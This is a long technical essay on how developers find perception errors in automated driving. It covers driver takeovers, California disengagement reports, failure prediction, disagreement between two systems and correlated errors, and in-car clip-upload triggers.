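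In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the video showed a relevant vehicle ahead that was missing from the logged signals, appeared in them late, or didn't match them. A perception error would look like this in such a log. But Wang and Zhou did not identify the cause, and they say the problem can't be traced to a particular sensor, tracker or factory controller from the recordings. They also couldn't see which vehicle the factory systems had selected to follow. In some clips, the driving system may have detected the vehicle correctly even though the recorded signals did not include it.

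This worked well for directing reviewers' attention. The 749 clips total about four hours of video, so there was one discrepancy for every two and a half minutes of footage. The 97 cases don't give a failure rate, though, because the takeovers that the indicators didn't select weren't reviewed in this way.

The indicators were also poorly suited to finding confident misses. Time-to-collision can only be calculated if the log contains a vehicle ahead. If the perception system missed that vehicle completely, the clip could qualify only through another extreme value, such as very hard braking. A driver who saw the missed vehicle early and braked gently would probably not have triggered any of the nine indicators. The discrepancy label also covers only vehicles ahead, so a missed pedestrian would not count. The 5,781 screened clips total about 32 hours of video, so a small team could watch them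 all to look for misses that the indicators did not flag.

### Choosing the time window

A developer looking for the error behind a takeover has to decide which seconds to inspect. The disengagement, the logged switch from automated to manual control, is the obvious reference point, although in 65.6% of the ADAS-TO takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before it. In many cars, pressing the brake turns the system off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, less than two frames of the video, but some frames logged as automated driving already show the effect of the driver's braking.

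The delay between the error and the driver's first movement is longer. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, a 2021 study of crashes and disengagements in California, cites average reaction times of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds for test drivers whose cars had alerted them to a failure. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 24 metres in that time. A driver who gets no alert must first notice the problem, which presumably takes longer. The window should therefore start several seconds before the driver's first input and end at that input.

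The most extreme measurements tend to come after the driver takes over. In 2,031 of the ADAS-TO takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the switch to manual control. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. A search that picks the frame with the lowest value will therefore often pick one where the human is already driving, and by then the perception system may have detected the vehicle it had missed.

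Wang and Zhou also looked for signs of trouble before the takeover by comparing the car with a simulated human. They fitted a formula to the way drivers braked after 822 takeovers:

$$a = -3.21\,v^{0.74}\,s^{-0.22}\,\Lambda$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration, $v$ is the car's speed and $s$ is the gap to the vehicle ahead. The "looming", $\Lambda$, is the closing speed divided by the gap. The formula uses the gap and looming from about a third of a second earlier. For a car travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a vehicle and closing at 6 m/s, it gives braking of about 3.3 m/s².

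The formula was then applied to the approach before the takeover. The simulation starts from the car's real position and speed one second earlier and shows whether the real car is closing faster than a typical human would allow. For every 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter second were about 20% higher.

This comparison lets a developer separate takeovers that followed an unusual approach from those that didn't. But adding it to a model that already used speed and distance only slightly improved the model's ability to predict disengagements, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison also requires the vehicle ahead to be in the log, so it can't help when the perception system has missed that vehicle.

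### Takeovers without a failure

Researchers at MIT labelled a similar number of takeovers in an older study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. Its abstract reports 18,928 disengagements of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Annotators found 8,729 "tricky situations" (challenging scenarios) in these, which leaves more than 10,000 disengagements without one. Several people discussed each tricky situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they concluded that every driver had.

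Rei's breakdown in *MIT Study*, a reader's summary on the news site Slashdot, gives a slightly different total of 8,682 situations. The driver acted in anticipation of danger in 90.6% of them and reacted quickly to it in 4.5%. The rest were classed as "other".

A high share of takeovers happen because the driver anticipates a problem, which is good for safety but makes takeovers harder to interpret when mining for edge cases. If a driver takes over before a difficult merge, reviewers can't tell whether the car would have handled it, so they can't treat the takeover as proof that something was wrong. They can still use the clip to check perception by comparing the detector's outputs up to that point with the video.

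The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* criticises how the MIT researchers chose and trained their drivers. The researchers checked the driving records of short-term participants and gave them more training than an ordinary buyer receives. They recruited the Tesla owners partly through online forums, where enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. The article also objects to the lack of peer review and points out that the data contained no crashes. Its author, Edward Niedermeyer, discloses that the lead researcher had blocked him on Twitter, but the objections about sampling don't depend on that dispute.

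The perfect score has another problem. The annotators started from disengagements, so their sample would have missed any hazard that the driver never noticed and that passed harmlessly.

Drivers give further reasons for taking over when the system hasn't failed. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users. Some switched the system off because they enjoy driving, were in a hurry or didn't know the road. Others did so because a passenger was uncomfortable, or because the car's behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users. Users also described failures, such as the car steering towards adjacent traffic or running red lights. In a log, braking out of embarrassment may look much like braking for a cyclist the system missed.

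### What California's reports recorded

The best-known public records of disengagements come from California, which collects them from companies that test self-driving cars there. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports. Human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements. Some of them took over only as a precaution, so this figure may overstate how often people notice problems that the cars do not.

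The two were hard to tell apart from the reports, because only 4% of the reports had distinct descriptions. Among the disengagements with a known cause, Khan and colleagues attributed 17% to perception, 24% to predicting what other road users would do, and 21% to planning. They based these categories on their interpretation of the testers' brief accounts, and some of the planning failures may have begun with an unrecorded perception error.

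Earlier reports were no better. Khan and colleagues describe a study of 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018. Its researchers discarded about 147,000 reports from two companies, in which the explanation for every disengagement by a human was "operator takeover".

The counts are also hard to compare between companies. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) notes that there was no accepted standard for when a disengagement should occur, and The Robot Report writes that each company decided for itself what counted as one. People still use the numbers to judge companies. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, drew attention to the delivery and robotaxi developer Nuro, which reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 (one every 2,044 miles) and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025 (one every 646). The software may have got worse, but harder routes or more cautious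 test drivers could also explain the change.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept that a trend in disengagements can help a company plan its testing, but argue against basing safety claims on such a trend.

The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026). They don't cover Tesla's large fleet of customer cars. Tesla again recorded no autonomous test miles in California, according to *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026).

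In April 2026, California adopted new regulations that require companies to report data on system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The department removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the new rules, a company reports a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably.

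This should remove many precautionary takeovers from the public data, and it may also remove confident errors. A detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning, which is the kind of hazard that SOTIF covers, and it is unclear whether companies will report a takeover that follows such a miss. The change affects only what companies must send to the state, so they can still search their own logs for every takeover.

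### Learning from takeovers

Developers can also train software to recognise the situations that lead to takeovers, then run it over recordings in which nobody intervened. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, took an early step in this direction without using any takeovers. They trained a network to predict a human driver's steering angle and speed from front-camera video, then counted a failure whenever its prediction was too far from what the human did:

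$$|A_t-\bar A_t| \ge T_a \quad\text{or}\quad |S_t-\bar S_t| \ge T_s$$

$A_t$ and $S_t$ are the human's steering angle and speed at time $t$, and the barred versions are the network's predictions. The strictest limits were 5 degrees of steering-wheel angle and 2 km/h, and the loosest were 10 degrees and 5 km/h. A second network learned to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds.

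Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, then tested both on the third. A network makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data, so a predictor trained on the same part would have predicted too few failures.

The test ranked scenes by predicted failure and handed the worst ones to the human driver. With a quarter of the driving in human hands, this improved the paper's measure of safety by 19% with the strictest limits and 154% with the loosest, compared with handing over the same amount of driving at regular intervals. The predictor also did better than handing over the scenes in which the driving network was most uncertain. This suggests that past mistakes can reveal difficult scenes that a network's own uncertainty does not.

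However, many of the "failures" were not mistakes. The driving network didn't know the planned route, so it might go straight at a junction where the human turned. Both choices could be safe, and a limit on steering angle can't distinguish a legitimate alternative from an error.

From 2020 onward, Kuhn and colleagues trained failure predictors on recorded disengagements. This ties the labels more closely to real problems on the road, but the predictors can also learn when drivers tend to be cautious.

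Recent work mostly uses takeovers to retrain the driving system. *DRARL* (2025) first looks for the reason behind each disengagement, defining this reason as a period of behaviour that the system has rarely encountered. This definition makes it possible to compute the reason from few examples, but it assumes that the cause was unusual. It would not explain a takeover that happened because the detector missed an ordinary-looking pedestrian.

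*TakeAD* (2025) avoids the problem of unreliable drivers by using a simulator. A rule-based expert runs in the background and takes over when it detects an abnormal action or a risk of collision. The expert has perfect perception because the simulator supplies the ground truth.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used real takeovers and tried to correct for the drivers' faults. They collected 11,162 segments from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each with up to 30 seconds on either side of the takeover. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5%, and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. A car trained simply to copy the recorded drives would learn to brake late from drivers who braked late, and to avoid sensible manoeuvres that drivers had interrupted.

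So Ren and colleagues gave the system more paths to choose from. They added the driver's correction, moved 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and the car's own planned paths with random variations. A separate network learned to score these options. In normal driving and after takeovers, it learned to give higher scores to paths close to the one the car followed. In the six seconds before a takeover, it learned to score the recorded path lower compared with the alternatives. Ren and colleagues then replaced the recorded path as a training target only within those six seconds and only where another path scored clearly higher, which happened in about 34% of cases.

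The retrained system passed 81.6% of 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeover logs, up from 70.9% before retraining. Direct copying of the recorded drives reached 75.3%. In a separate comparison, success fell to about 76% when corrections were moved earlier by no more than 1.5 seconds. This fits the idea that drivers often act much later than the best moment, although the surrounding traffic in these simulations only replayed its recorded movements and didn't react to the car.

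Ren and colleagues used human takeovers to retrain only the parts of the network that plan and select a path, and left its perception unchanged. The car then drove better in similar scenes, and nobody had to identify the objects it had missed. To correct the perception system as well, someone would still have to check its outputs against the video.

### Errors that no driver corrects

Some errors never appear in takeover data because the driver misses them too. Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot danger from “passive vigilance” effect* (2020) describes a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. A Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane into the marked area between a motorway and an exit ramp, and the inattentive driver didn't correct it before it hit the concrete barrier at the end. If there had been open tarmac instead of a barrier, the same error could have gone unnoticed, with neither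 a crash nor a takeover to reveal it.

Drivers are also less likely to catch errors if they are not watching the road. CarAdvice's *Tesla drivers take their eyes off the road when using Autopilot* reports another MIT study's finding that drivers looked away more when Autopilot was on. Hecker and colleagues warned that this problem grows as automation improves, because people who rarely have to intervene get bored. As failures become rarer, takeovers may therefore capture a smaller share of them.

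Even an attentive driver can struggle to see in conditions where a camera fails. At dusk, for example, both may miss a pedestrian in dark clothes. If they do, a developer won't find the pedestrian by combining takeovers with a search of confidence scores.

Other errors have no consequence for a driver to react to. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb. That harmless error would have been a valuable warning, because the next pedestrian the detector misses may keep walking.

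Driverless cars have nobody on board to take over. In California, a company must test a light vehicle with a safety driver for 50,000 miles before driverless testing. Even if the driver never had to intervene, the company could only conclude from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that failures needing a takeover occur less often than about once every 17,000 miles.

Once a car has no safety driver, the nearest substitute for a takeover is a request for remote assistance. The car can send one to a human operator when it can't determine how to continue, for example at a blocked lane. These requests help find situations that the system detected as difficult. They are a weaker signal than takeovers because the car must first detect that it needs help. If its detector misses a person carrying a wardrobe box, for example, that error won't trigger a request.

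## What does disagreement between two systems reveal?

A takeover records a disagreement between the driving system and a person, so it needs an attentive person in the car. A second driving system can replace that person. A developer runs both systems on the same recording and looks for moments where their outputs differ. If only one answer can be right, at least one of the systems is wrong at each of those moments. The comparison needs no labels, and it can expose an error that one system makes with high confidence, because the other may still give a different answer. It misses errors that both systems make in the same way.

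### Arguing Machines

*Arguing Machines*, an MIT project that Fridman, Ding and colleagues published in several versions from 2017 to 2019, was an early test of this idea on real driving. It compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with that of a neural network the team had trained. The team treated Autopilot as a black box, recording its steering without access to its detections or confidence scores. The cars had the first generation of Autopilot, which used a perception system from Mobileye.

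The training data came from 420 hours of driving, or about 45 million frames, in which Autopilot steered one of 16 Teslas. Cars mostly drive straight ahead, so a network trained on every frame could do well by always predicting an angle near zero. To prevent this, the researchers capped the number of frames from each one-degree range of steering angle between −10 and 10 degrees. This left about 100,000 frames for training and 50,000 for validation. Each input to the network combined three differences between frames a third of a second apart, which together covered the past second. This gave the most accurate steering of the five kinds of input the researchers tried.

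To compare the two systems, they limited both steering angles to the range from −10 to 10 degrees and divided them by 10. They then added up the differences over 30 frames, or one second, and flagged the moment if the total was above a threshold:

$$D_t=\sum_{i=t-29}^{t}|a_i-b_i|, \qquad \text{flag if } D_t>10$$

$a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scaled angles from Autopilot and the network. (The paper doesn't specify absolute differences, but signed ones would cancel out if the network steered first to one side of Autopilot and then to the other.) The total ranges from 0 to 60, and a threshold of 10 corresponds to an average difference of 3.3 degrees over one second. If Autopilot holds the wheel straight while the network steers 4 degrees to the left, the total is 12 and the function flags the moment, but at 3 degrees the total is 9 and it doesn't. Because of the limit, the total misses some differences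 in sharp bends, where 15 degrees and 40 degrees both count as 10.

Fridman and colleagues also built a version that ran inside a Tesla and warned the driver on a screen, with a delay of less than 200 milliseconds. They report that it appeared to work reliably during an evening rush hour, but they don't give error rates for that drive.

### What the 90.4% figure measures

According to the paper's abstract, the method could predict 90.4% of the disengagements that people had labelled as challenging. But the evaluation in the body of the paper doesn't separate challenging disengagements from routine ones. Fridman and colleagues treated all 6,500 disengagements, some started by the driver and some by Autopilot, as cases that a human handled better.

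The 90.4% is 100% minus the average of two error rates, not a share of disengagements. The researchers defined a disengagement period as the five seconds before a disengagement and the one second after it, and sampled windows evenly from these periods and from the rest of the driving. They then measured the share of ordinary windows that the function flagged and the share of disengagement windows that it didn't. At the best threshold, these two error rates averaged 9.6%.

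Half of the test windows came from disengagement periods, but such periods are much rarer on the road. The 6,500 periods of six seconds add up to 10.8 hours, or 2.6% of the 420 hours. If both error rates were 9.6%, the precision on ordinary driving would be

$$\frac{0.904\times0.026}{0.904\times0.026+0.096\times0.974}\approx0.20$$

The function would flag about 7 minutes of every hour, and 1.4 of those minutes would fall within a disengagement period. Over the whole dataset, a reviewer would have to watch about 49 hours.

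This calculation assumes that the disengagement periods don't overlap and all fall within the 420 hours. It also assumes that the two error rates are equal, because the paper's text gives only their average. If the function flagged 5% of ordinary windows and missed 14.2% of disengagement windows, the precision would be 31%. If those rates were swapped, it would be 15%. Results on new drives would probably be somewhat worse, because the researchers appear to have chosen the threshold using the same windows they used to calculate the score.

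A precision of 20% is nearly eight times the base rate, so the signal is useful for choosing what to watch. But the 20% refers to disengagements, and only 46% of disengagements in the larger MIT study involved a tricky situation. If the same share applied here, about 9% of the flagged time would involve a tricky situation, and only some of those situations would involve a perception error.

### Whose steering was it?

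Each disengagement period includes one second in which the driver already has control. The version in the car read the current steering angle from the vehicle's internal data network, and one of the paper's figures labels this signal as coming from "Autopilot or Human". If the recorded data used the same signal, the function was comparing the neural network's prediction with the driver's steering during that second. A driver who takes over to leave the lane will often turn the wheel by more than 3.3 degrees, while a neural network trained on lane-keeping will keep predicting the angle for staying in lane, so the function would detect a takeover that had already happened.

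That second can't explain the whole result. If the windows are spread evenly, it contains about a sixth of them. Even if the function flagged all of those, it would still have to flag 88% of the rest to reach 90.4% overall. But drivers often begin to act before the logged switch, so their steering may affect earlier windows too. Ending each period at the driver's first input would show how much of the signal comes from Autopilot alone.

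A more basic weakness is that the network was trained to imitate Autopilot, including its mistakes. If Autopilot regularly drifted towards the barrier where a motorway and an exit ramp divide, a network trained on enough of those drives would learn to drift as well, and the two would agree. A network trained on human steering, like the one Hecker and colleagues built, would avoid this problem but would also flag harmless differences in style and route.

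Comparing steering also misses many perception errors. When the person with the wardrobe box crosses the road, the right response is usually to brake. Autopilot could miss the person and hold the wheel straight, as the second network would. To find that error, a developer would have to compare what the two systems detected, not how they steered.

### Errors that both systems make

Fridman and colleagues also tested the idea on labelled photographs, where they could count the errors that the comparison missed. They used the validation images of ImageNet, a large public collection of categorised photographs, with ResNet-50 as the primary system and VGG-16, an older network, as the secondary one. The two gave different labels to 11,645 images, or 23.3% of the set. The researchers then assumed that a person reviewed all of these and always chose the right label.

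Reviewing the images on which the two systems disagreed reduced the error rate of the primary system, ResNet-50, from 25.2% to 10.7%. Reviewing the same number of randomly chosen images would have reduced it only to 19.3%. But about 42% of ResNet-50's original errors remained, because VGG-16 had given those images the same wrong label and so nobody reviewed them.

The published error rates are enough to work out how often each outcome occurred:

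| Outcome | Share of images | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | No |
| Only VGG-16 wrong | 8.8% | Yes |
| Only ResNet-50 wrong | 5.0% | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different labels | 9.5% | Yes |
| Both wrong, with the same label | 10.7% | No |

Both networks were wrong on 20.2% of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 7.3% (25.2% of 29.0%). Agreement was also weak evidence that they were right, since they both gave the same wrong label to about one in seven of the images they agreed on.

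Missed objects are harder to catch by comparing two systems than wrong labels are, because two detectors that miss the same pedestrian both output nothing and so agree. Two classifiers that are both wrong can still choose different labels, as they did in nearly half of the shared errors on ImageNet. If they had chosen the same wrong label every time, reviewing the disagreements would have left an error rate of 20.2%, or 80% of the original errors.

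### Can disagreement measure the error rate?

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates of the two systems, $s$ the share of cases in which they give the same wrong answer, and $d$ the share in which they give different wrong answers. The disagreement rate is then

$$D = e_1+e_2-2s-d$$

For the ImageNet test this gives 25.2 + 29.0 − 21.4 − 9.5 = 23.3%. The disagreement rate can never exceed the sum of the two error rates, and it equals that sum only if the systems never fail on the same case. Disagreement is therefore a lower limit on the systems' combined error rate. If two detectors disagree on 2% of objects, their error rates add up to at least 2%, but could add up to far more.

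For two networks with the same error rate $e$, the disagreement rate can lie between 0 and $2e$. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that it is often close to $e$. They trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same small images, changing only the random starting values or the order of the examples. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. A developer could apparently estimate a network's error rate by training it twice and counting disagreements on new images, without labelling them.

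Their explanation depends on calibration. Suppose a developer trains many such networks, and for a certain group of images 80% of the networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog". If these votes are calibrated, 80% of the images show cats. A network picked at random is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the error and disagreement rates are equal, on average over training runs, whenever the votes are calibrated in this sense. Otherwise, they differ by at most the calibration error.

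This is less helpful for finding confident errors. In the example, two random networks give the same wrong answer with probability 0.16, so comparing them misses half of each network's errors, even though it estimates the error rate perfectly. The same is true of any question with two possible answers, such as whether a pedestrian is present. Calibrated votes must also be right whenever they are unanimous. If every network misses the person with the wardrobe box, the votes aren't calibrated for that scene, and disagreement underestimates the error.

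In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the argument is circular. A developer needs labels to check that the votes are calibrated on new data, and could use the same labels to measure the error rate directly. Without labels, the developer has to assume that calibration carries over from one dataset to another. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on a standard set of small images. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, and was worse still on a second dataset that included pictures from another source.

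They did find that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the relationship is real in their data even though calibration doesn't explain it. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues also found that it held across many changes of image style, with exceptions such as networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

For driving, the margin of error matters more than the trend. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the calibration error is 0.001, the theorem allows the estimate to be off by 100 in 100,000, a hundred times the failure rate itself.

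### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers argued about shared errors long before neural networks drove cars. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting step compares the results. Some engineers also proposed using two versions to make testing cheaper, by running both on a very large number of inputs and assuming that the output is right whenever they agree. A search for disagreement between driving systems relies on the same reasoning, which works only if the two systems rarely make the same mistake.

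In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

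The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If each program had failed independently at its own rate, there would have been about 126 such tests. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which rules out chance. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program had to use the angle between three points to check whether they lay on a straight line. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. This mistake made two of the programs fail 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Similar backgrounds don't seem to explain the shared faults, since all those the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities.

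Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. They also suggest that compilers and tests tend to remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults further and concluded that minor differences in how the programs were developed would do little to prevent shared failures.

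The experiment used students and short programs and covered a single problem. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed the work. The researchers had concluded only that a second version may add less reliability than it would if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless.

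It is also difficult to show that a particular pair of systems fails independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. Suppose two detectors each miss one object in 10,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same object about once in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take 300 million labelled objects with no shared misses, which would cost about $11 million at the BDD price.

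### What makes two systems fail differently?

A developer can still choose a second system whose errors overlap less with those of the first. *Error consistency* measures the overlap. *LAION-C* (2025), a test set of distorted images, gives the formula as

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which both systems are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share that independent errors would produce. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that the systems fail on exactly the same cases. For the two ImageNet networks, the table above gives about 0.65.

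Disagreement between two detectors reveals more errors when their network designs differ. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. One of them, YOLOv8n, was wrong on about 19% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. When they paired it with an older detector from the same family, both were wrong on about 16%, so the second detector could expose only a small part of the first one's errors. When they paired it with FCOS, which has a different design, both were wrong on about 8%.

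The better pair also creates more work, because a reviewer would have to check every object on which exactly one detector was wrong. The share of such objects rose from about 9% with the related detector to 19% with FCOS. Each additional detector helped less than the one before. With five different designs, all five were still wrong together on about 4% of objects, and Nagao and Machida point out that no voting method can recover those.

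Using different training data seems to have little effect on how often two networks disagree. When Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on entirely separate images, the networks disagreed only slightly more often than pairs trained on the same images. One reason may be that separate samples from the same source lack the same rare cases. For example, two companies that both record in sunny suburbs could have no footage in common and still have almost no examples of people carrying wardrobe boxes in the rain.

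Shared pretraining can have a similar effect. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) studied six vision-language models by blurring the part of an image that a question was about and measuring how much the answer changed. The models tended to ignore the same images, even across model families, which Zhang suggests is due to their similar pretraining on image-text pairs. In six of the examples, three models all answered wrongly with confidence above 0.99. The questions were about everyday images, not driving, but searching for low confidence or disagreement would miss errors of this kind.

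Detectors that use different sensors have different physical limits, but their errors are not completely independent. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects from recorded drives. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The lidar detector also missed 58% of the objects that the camera detector missed. The error consistency was about 0.39, lower than for the two ImageNet networks, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

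Much of this overlap comes from distance, because a far-away object covers few pixels and returns few laser pulses. Both detectors missed 58.3% of objects beyond 50 metres but 5.2% within 10 metres, where the error consistency was only about 0.16. A second sensor is therefore most informative about nearby objects, which a car has the least time to avoid. It helps less when a fault affects both sensors or occurs before the system combines their data, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns.

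Humans may be the most independent second system available. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and vision models on distorted images. One person's misclassification of an image predicted another person's response better than it predicted any model's. If that carries over to the road, drivers should notice many objects that a detector misses, which would help explain why takeovers are valuable even though many are routine. The result also suggests giving the second system a different task from the detector's. A network that learns from human drivers when to brake has a training target that doesn't come from any detector, so an object that the detector always misses can still affect the network's training.

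Improving the models may not reduce the overlap in their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, and that more accurate models' errors overlapped more. It isn't known whether driving detectors follow this trend, but they could if developers adopt the same successful designs and pretrained networks and eliminate the easy errors first.

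### Choosing images for annotators

Two recent traffic datasets used disagreement between detectors to choose which images people should label. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) covers Indian traffic, and *BMD-45* (2026) uses images from fixed traffic cameras in cities in developing countries. For both, the researchers ran several detectors on each image and compared their vehicle counts for each class. The disagreement score combines the overall variation in these counts with the largest difference between any two detectors for a single class. The researchers also calculated a difficulty score, which is higher for images with many or overlapping objects. Human annotators then labeled the images that scored highly.

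Counting takes little computation because the software doesn't have to match individual boxes, but it loses information. If one detector finds only the motorcycle on the left and another finds only the one on the right, their counts agree. The difficulty score also favours crowded scenes. A quiet street with a single motorcycle that every detector misses would get a low score on both measures.

Repeated use of the method can make this worse. Each time developers label the disputed images and retrain, they mostly remove errors that only one system made. Errors that both make remain unlabeled in the recordings. Knight and Leveson similarly suspected that testing may have removed the unusual faults and left the shared ones. In the ImageNet example, a network that learned the right label for every disputed image would still be wrong on 10.7% of the images, and its disagreements with the other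 network would no longer reveal any of its own mistakes. A falling disagreement rate can therefore mean that a detector has improved, that the two detectors have become more alike, or both. Auditing a random sample of the images on which they agree could distinguish these explanations, if the developer can afford a large enough sample.

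## How does a car decide which moments to send back?

A developer needs the recording of a drive to compare two detectors on it or to audit the frames on which they agree. Customers' cars film far more than a company can upload or keep. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports an October 2025 post in which Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, said the company's fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, a conference talk from the same month, Elluswamy (2025) said this was more than Tesla could ever store. A dataset that Tesla built in 2021 held one million ten-second videos and took up 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes). One day of the fleet's driving, stored in the same way, would fill nearly 1,600 such datasets.

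Most of the selection has to happen in the car. The car runs triggers, which are rules or small classifiers that make it save and upload a clip, and it discards the rest of the footage. A poor trigger therefore does more harm than a poor search of an archive. A developer can change an archive search and run it again, but a new trigger can't recover footage that the cars have already discarded, and nobody knows what that footage contained.

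### Braking and swerving

Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006), in *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study*, avoided this problem by recording everything. They fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with radar, motion sensors and five channels of video, and collected about 47,000 hours of driving. Staff fetched the data by driving to each car and plugging a cable into a socket near its rear number plate. The researchers ran the triggers on the stored data because, they explained, setting them beforehand might have permanently lost valuable events.

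Most of these triggers were thresholds on the car's movement, measured in g (1 g is 9.8 m/s²). One flagged braking or acceleration of at least 0.6 g. Another flagged braking between 0.4 and 0.5 g if the time-to-collision was 4 seconds or less and the vehicle ahead was within 100 feet. Others flagged a sideways acceleration of 0.7 g, or a swerve and return within three seconds. Drivers could also press a button on the dashboard.

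The researchers started with very loose thresholds and had reviewers sort the flagged events into valid and invalid. They then gradually tightened the thresholds, aiming to miss fewer than 10% of valid events with a false-alarm rate below 30%. Ordinary drivers' braking and steering vary too much to meet both targets, so the researchers accepted many more false alarms to keep misses low.

Reviewers viewed more than 110,000 events and judged 10,548 valid. Of those, 1,423 involved risky driving but no conflict, which leaves 9,125 real conflicts, or about one in twelve flagged events. Most of the conflicts were minor, and only 830 were crashes or near-crashes, fewer than one in 130 flagged events.

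A much larger successor, the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), followed about 3,400 drivers between 2010 and 2013. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, report how often each of its triggers was valid. Sudweeks (2015), in *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms*, gives counts for the 100-Car triggers, from which one can calculate the same share:

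| Trigger | Valid in 100-Car | Valid in SHRP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking (100-Car also included hard acceleration) | 32% | 22% |
| Short time-to-collision with the vehicle ahead | 17% | Not used |
| High sideways acceleration | 3% | 2% |
| Rapid change in turning (yaw) rate | 2% | 3% |

The two studies used different thresholds and slightly different definitions of a valid event, but in both, hard braking indicated a valid event far more reliably than swerving did. In SHRP 2, it was also more reliable than the drivers' own button presses, only 15% of which marked a valid event.

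A faulty sensor can make a trigger look worse than it is. One vehicle in the 100-Car study produced about 65,000 of the roughly 86,000 yaw-rate triggers, and Sudweeks attributes such excessive counts to problems with the hardware or data. There were 51 false triggers for every valid one, but there would have been only about 12 without that vehicle, assuming nearly all of its triggers were false. If a fleet operator pays for each upload, one such car could use up a large share of the budget.

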